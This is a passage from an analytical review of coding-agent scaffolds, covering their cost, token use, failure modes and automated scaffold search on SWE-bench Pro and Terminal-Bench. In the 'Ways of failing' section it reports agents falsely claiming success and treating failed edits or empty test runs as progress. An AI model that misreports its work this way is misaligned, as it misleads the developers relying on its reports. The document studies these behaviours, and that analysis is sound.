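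The price per token also affects a scaffold's cost. Model providers charge much less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, because they can reuse stored computation. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Zheng and colleagues paid one-fiftieth as much for this cached input as for uncached input. A scaffold that keeps rewriting its history loses the discount. With Qwen 3.6-flash, nanobot sent 466 million uncached input tokens, compared with 33 to 45 million for the four scaffolds that scored higher. It was the most expensive of the seven scaffolds.

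This may explain why shorter contexts didn't always save money in the position paper's experiment. Moving Kimi K2.6 from the minimal to the improved scaffold cut its token use from 60.4 million to 43.7 million but raised the cost from $24 to $30. For GPT-5.4, the same change cut the cost from $34 to $22 and raised the score by 3.5 points.

Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score either. On Claw-SWE-Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest in Hermes Agent, which cost $36, while ZeroClaw cost $99 and scored 5.6 points lower. GenericAgent was the cheapest scaffold with every model. With DeepSeek it cost about 5 cents per solved task, compared with 13 cents for Hermes Agent, so it could be sensible for someone with many unimportant bugs to fix.

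Vats and Golev report the largest difference in token use. OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 1.5 million with MiniMax M2.5, roughly 40 times as many as Goose. These figures include tokens from failed attempts, which is reasonable because users pay for those too.

However, Goose's figures look too low. They imply about 13,500 tokens per task with Qwen, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. An agent normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history every turn, and these alone should exceed 750 tokens. Goose's counter may therefore have recorded only part of the usage, such as the size of the final context. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible contributor. Comparing OpenCode with OpenHands-SDK is safer because both totals include cached tokens. The two scored the same with each model, but OpenCode used 1.4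 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

### Ways of failing

Vats and Golev also argue that each scaffold has its own typical failures, whichever model it runs. In their classification, Goose mostly stops without reporting success, OpenHands-SDK often falsely reports success or runs out of turns, and OpenCode tends to run out of time. They conclude that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success.

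The way failures were classified makes that advice doubtful. A failure counts as a false claim of success only if the agent called a finish command. Goose and OpenCode had no such failures in 200 attempts between them. This is more likely because they have no finish command, or because the software didn't record it, than because they never made a false claim. OpenCode also couldn't run out of turns, because it had no turn limit. Time-outs, which the software recorded the same way for all three scaffolds, were fairly similar, with 15 in OpenCode, 11 in OpenHands-SDK and 10 in Goose, out of 100 attempts each.

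The difference in how many turns passed without a file change or a new command seems less dependent on these rules. OpenCode averaged about two such turns per task, while Goose averaged 0.2 to 0.3. Some of those turns may have contained useful reasoning, but a developer watching the session would have had to wait for them.

In the position paper, the types of failure changed as the scaffolds gained features. With the minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke other parts of the program. The improved scaffold reduced malformed commands and repeated searching, but agents still sometimes mistook a failed edit or an empty test run for progress. The full scaffold's checks caught many of these mistakes before submission.

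On some tasks, a large score gap between scaffolds can also come from how the agent writes up its answer. In *ShellBench*'s restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they had relied on, as the grader required. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw.

On V2, how agents spent their time depended more on the model than on the scaffold. GLM-5.3 spent 30% to 58% of its time testing and building, and Inkling spent 42% to 51% of its time reading and searching. The median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful one, so agents usually didn't fail by giving up early.

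Agents that ran tests after their last edit had about twice the odds of solving the task. This held for all three models and after adjusting for scaffold, language and session length. A scaffold that prompts every agent to run these tests might raise scores, but the correlation could also exist because agents are more likely to reach a final test when the task is going well.

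## Experiments that change one part of a scaffold or search for a better one

Two finished scaffolds usually differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them rarely shows which difference matters. Some researchers instead hold the model and most of the scaffold fixed and change one part. Others have a second agent rewrite the scaffold many times and keep the version that scores highest.

### Patch text and file edits

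The largest gain from a single change came from changing how an agent submits its work. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw with two versions of the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to their 350-task benchmark. With the bare adapter, the model wrote its patch as text. With the full adapter, it edited the files in the repository, and the benchmark software exported the changes with Git. Over three runs with each adapter, the average resolve rate rose from 19.3% to 71.2%, and the share of patches that failed to apply fell from 69.1% to under 1.5%.

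A text patch has to give line numbers, line counts and the unchanged lines around each edit, all matching the file exactly. One wrong count or missing line break can make the patch unusable, even if the repair is good. Of the bare adapter's patches that did apply, about 62% solved their task, compared with about 72% for the full adapter. If the rest had applied and succeeded at the same rate, the bare adapter would have scored about 62%, so patches that failed to apply account for just over 40 of the 52 points. This estimate may be slightly too high, because fixes for easy bugs tend to be short and so are more likely to apply.

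GLM 5.1 could evidently repair most of these bugs already, and the full adapter let its repairs reach the grader. OpenHands had caused the same kind of loss in Go by printing tabs as spaces. Once nearly every patch applies, better patch export can add at most another 1.5 points, so the 52-point gap is weak evidence about the choice between two working scaffolds.

### Search and editing tools

Much of the evidence on search tools for SWE-bench Pro comes from companies that sell them. Morph, for example, claims that its tool adds 2.1 to 2.2 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* repeats that claim and adds that the tool reverses the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper presents this reversal as an interaction between model and scaffold. But if every model gains nearly the same amount, the order can hardly change unless only one of the two models has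 the tool.

In *Confucius Code Agent*, Wong, Qi and colleagues (2025) report that their scaffold, developed at Meta and Harvard, scored 52.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. For the same model, they list SWE-agent at 43.6% and Live-SWE-agent, which can change its own prompts, tools and settings during a task, at 45.8%. They attribute the differences entirely to the scaffolds.

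However, the SWE-agent baseline looks too low. The Qwen team measured 50.5% for the same pairing, even after deleting the later commit history that Wong and colleagues apparently left in the repositories. With that score as the baseline, Confucius's lead would shrink from 9.1 points to 2.2, and Live-SWE-agent would fall behind SWE-agent. With Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, Confucius scored 2.3 and 3.0 points above the results the models' developers reported, so a lead of two or three points over a well-configured scaffold seems more realistic than nine.

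Wong and colleagues also switched parts of Confucius on and off, using 100 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks:

| Model | Tools | Context management | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Simple | No | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refined | No | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refined | Yes | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Refined | No | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Refined | Yes | 48.6% |

The simple tools offer basic file editing and a command line. A "meta-agent" produced the refined ones by repeatedly building, testing and revising the scaffold. One refinement is an error message that appears when an edit's search text doesn't match the file. The message includes the closest match, the exact difference, and an instruction to correct the text and try again instead of creating a new file or switching to a shell command.

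The refined tools added seven points for Sonnet 4.5. If the two versions had different outcomes on about 20 of the 100 tasks, a difference that large would appear by chance in 10% to 20% of single-run comparisons. Wong and colleagues say they average three runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In the Qwen team's reruns, Sonnet 4.5 gained a similar amount with SWE-agent's editing tools, but Opus 4.5 gained much less. Seven points may therefore be typical of Sonnet 4.5 and too high for stronger models.

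*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a test by the web company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Vercel used its own tasks, so the result may not carry over to fixing code in a repository.

### Context management and notes

Confucius manages context in two ways. When a session approaches the model's context limit, a separate model call summarises the earlier turns, keeping the goals, decisions, errors and remaining work. The scaffold replaces the old turns with this summary and leaves recent messages unchanged. The agent can also save notes to files during the task and look them up later. The experiment turned both features on or off together, so it can't separate their effects.

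Together they added 6.6 points for Sonnet 4 but only 0.6 for the newer Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may handle a long, untidy history better, or the difference between the two gains may be due to chance.

The choice of tasks probably hides part of the benefit. Without context management, many sessions exceeded the model's token limit and never finished, so Wong and colleagues compared the two versions only on tasks where both produced a working submission. This excludes many of the tasks where summarising would help most. The 0.6 points for Sonnet 4.5 therefore measure the benefit of summarising only on tasks that fit within the token limit without it. On the full benchmark, the gain over a scaffold with no context management could be much larger.

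Wong and colleagues also argue that context management keeps the agent robust when a fix spans many files. With context management, the agent resolved 57.8% of tasks whose fix changes one or two files and between 44% and 53% of tasks whose fix changes more. But they don't give the same breakdown without context management, so the agent might have been just as robust without it.

Another experiment tested memory between sessions. After a first run on SWE-bench Pro, a separate agent wrote notes on what had worked and failed in 151 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 then attempted the same tasks again with the notes available. Its average token use fell by 11%, and its score rose from 53.0% to 54.4%, a gain of about two tasks that could easily be chance. Because the tasks were the same in both runs, the experiment could not show whether notes from one bug help with the next, which is what a developer would want.

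### Checks and retries

On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, agents that ran tests after their last edit solved more tasks, but this was only a correlation. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a forced check directly on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers added one feature to a scaffold that had only a command line. When GPT-5.4 tried to finish, the scaffold made it check its result once more in a way that resembled the grader's tests.

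The score rose from 69.7% to 71.9% (from 62 tasks to 64), a difference well within chance. On the 30 tasks rated hard, it fell from 51.7% to 50.0%, and Lin and colleagues found that the check lengthened those sessions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a much larger gain on the same benchmark, from 52.8% to 66.5%, but the developer in that case had changed the prompt, the verification and the middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) all at once.

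*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on retries. Wang and colleagues gave three models five attempts at each task of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a single command-line tool. In one version, the attempts were independent and the model selected one as the best. In another, each attempt built on a summary of the previous one, and only the last was scored. They also tried spending the same budget on revising the scaffold, either separately for each task or once per round for all tasks. The scores are averages of two runs, and no method had access to the hidden tests.

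| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.9% | 75.3% | 59.4% | 68.2% |
| Five independent attempts, model picks one | 74.7% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| Five attempts in sequence | 73.0% | 73.0% | 61.8% | 69.3% |
| Scaffold revised for each task | 76.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Scaffold revised for all tasks | 71.4% | 69.7% | 61.3% | 67.4% |

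Independent attempts raised all three models' scores, by 4.1 points on average, but cost about five times as much as a single attempt. Having a model build on its earlier work raised scores by only 1.1 points on average and lowered GPT-5.4's score, perhaps because the model carried its early mistakes forward.

The models often produced a correct solution among their five attempts but did not select it. When Wang and colleagues used the hidden tests to choose among the attempts, the average score was 82.0%, which is 14.4 points above the 67.6% for single attempts in the same experiment. The models' own choices achieved little more than a quarter of that gain. A scaffold that checked solutions more reliably could therefore gain several points on these tasks without making the model any better at writing code.

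### How an automated search works

A developer usually improves a scaffold by reading failed sessions, guessing what went wrong, changing something and running the tasks again. *Meta-Harness* and *Agentic Harness Engineering* have agents do this work while the model being tested stays fixed.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts from a few working scaffolds, runs them on a set of tasks, and saves each one's code, scores and complete session logs in a folder. A coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) searches the folder with ordinary command-line tools, works out why earlier versions failed and writes new ones. If a new version passes a compatibility check, the software runs it on the same tasks and adds its logs to the folder, and the cycle repeats. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and returns the versions with the best combinations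 of accuracy and context length.

The complete logs seem to be essential. In a test on text classification, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read them, 34.6% when it had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had code, scores and written summaries. The Terminal-Bench search is an example of how the agent can use this history. Two early versions combined structural repairs with the same new prompt, and both did worse than before. The agent suspected the prompt, tested the repairs without it, and later switched to a safer change that added to the existing scaffold. That version became the best in the search.

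Lin and colleagues' system, AHE, starts from a single command-line tool so that any gain must come from the search. It keeps the prompt, tools, middleware, memory and other parts of the scaffold in separate files. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempts every task at least twice. A second agent reads the logs and reports the cause of each failure. A third edits the files and must predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it may break. After the next round, the system compares the predictions with the results and undoes edits that didn't work. The agents can't alter the grader, the model or its reasoning setting.

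The editing agent predicted what its edits would fix much more accurately than what they would break. About 34% of its predicted fixes came true, roughly five times the rate for random guesses, but only 12% of its predicted breakages did, about twice the random rate. A developer who accepts such edits without rerunning the old tasks could easily make the scaffold worse.

### Gains on the tasks used for the search

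AHE's ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% in the same comparison. But 77.0% is the best score from the ten rounds, measured on the same 89 tasks that guided the edits. If rerunning a scaffold changes 13% of outcomes, as Liu and Han found on hard Verified tasks, the best of ten equally good scaffolds would score about three points above their average. Chance could therefore account for a large part of the 7.3-point gain.

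Lin and colleagues also added four parts of the final scaffold to the original one at a time. Twelve written lessons in long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, new tools by 3.3 and the middleware with the forced check by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. Each score matches a whole number of solved tasks, so each probably comes from a single run, and only the memory result stands out much from the noise. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the complete scaffold gained. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts make the agent recheck its work, so combining them wastes turns.

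The same comparison adds to the evidence that GPT models perform especially poorly with Terminus-2. GPT-5.4 apparently scored 62.9% with Terminus-2, nine points below Codex, but AHE's equally minimal starting scaffold was only 2.2 points below Codex.

On the same 89 tasks, Lee and colleagues raised Opus 4.6's score from 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, one of their starting scaffolds, to 76.4%. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 33.7% to 37.6%. The researchers treat the benchmark as a problem to solve and say that a separate test set would have weakened the search too much. They checked the new scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks, which would catch a memorised answer but might miss a general-looking rule that happens to suit these 89 tasks.

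Zheng and colleagues used Meta-Harness to revise GenericAgent, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposing the changes. The revised scaffold scored 2.8 points higher with GLM 5.1, 6.6 with Qwen 3.6-flash and 3.4 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These gains were measured on the same tasks used for the search, and Zheng and colleagues warn against treating them as a fair comparison with other scaffolds. Even with this advantage, the revised scaffold scored below all five other scaffolds with every model. The changes recovered part of the score that GenericAgent had lost by saving tokens, but they more than doubled its cost with GLM 5.1.

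### Held-out tests

Lin and colleagues found that AHE's finished scaffold solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, only two tasks more than the original scaffold's 75.2%, though it used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the finished scaffold also raised the scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points. This is good evidence that the changes don't depend on GPT-5.4, but the search had used the same Terminal-Bench tasks.

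Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 unseen tasks for the final test. On those 34, the chosen scaffold scored the same as the original when averaged across the three models. It scored 1.2 points higher with Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4 and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini.

This search was weaker than Lin and colleagues' own, with half as many rounds and one attempt per task per round. Wang and colleagues had also switched off a component that gathers ideas from public coding agents, because it might import scaffolds already tuned to Terminal-Bench. If reruns again change 13% of outcomes, the average over 34 test tasks and two runs has a random error of about 2.5 points. A true gain of four or five points is therefore possible, but there is no evidence of one.

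Meta-Harness did improve scores on held-out tasks outside coding. Its text-classification scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best existing method. In mathematics, a scaffold that looks up solved examples raised the average score on 200 new olympiad-level problems by 4.7 points across five models, while a standard text search raised it by 3.4 points. Automated scaffold search can therefore find improvements that carry over to new tasks, but most of its published gains on coding benchmarks were measured on tasks used during the search.

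### Estimating gains after a model's release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) makes the broader argument that developers can substantially improve a model after training it. Score differences between current scaffolds show only how much those designs get out of a model, so they neither estimate nor limit the gains from later designs.

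Comparing only two scaffolds can understate how much the choice of scaffold affects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Lee and colleagues list Opus 4.6 at 58.0% in Claude Code and 62.9% in Terminus-2, a difference of 4.9 points, but the same model reached 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in ForgeCode. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the ForgeCode score from its public code, and some of these gains may come from tuning to the benchmark.

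The difference is larger still on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 in Claude Code and 43.3 in a scaffold designed for visual games. When Wang and colleagues let it write its own notes, skills and tools in the second scaffold as it played, the score rose to 77.5. Letting it save only notes raised the score to 59.3. Two scaffolds can therefore score about the same even when changing one of them would produce a large gain. A gain this large is unlikely on ordinary bug fixes, because these games reward adapting to an unfamiliar world and give constant feedback.

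A spread in scores can also exaggerate future gains. GLM 5.1 scores 52 points higher with one adapter than with another, but only someone who starts with the broken adapter can gain all 52. An estimate of gains after release should compare the best scaffold available on release day with later ones. The evaluator would run the same unchanged model in each, on tasks that the later scaffolds' developers hadn't used for tuning.

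Later scaffolds may make a model more reliable on tasks it can already solve, or they may let it solve new ones. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examines this by comparing an original scaffold with a Meta-Harness revision on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A revision that raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k has mainly improved reliability, while one that raises both lets the model solve tasks that it previously couldn't, or almost never did.

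Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test with five attempts. With the original scaffold, the three models solved an average of 82.0% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at least once. With five successive revisions of the scaffold, they solved 79.0%. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the revisions and GPT-5.4 mini did much worse, so this search added few tasks to those the models could already solve. But when the models used the original scaffold, were told after each attempt whether it had passed the hidden tests, and could build on their earlier work, they solved 87.1%. The success rate over five independent attempts is therefore not an upper limit on what the same model can do with better feedback.
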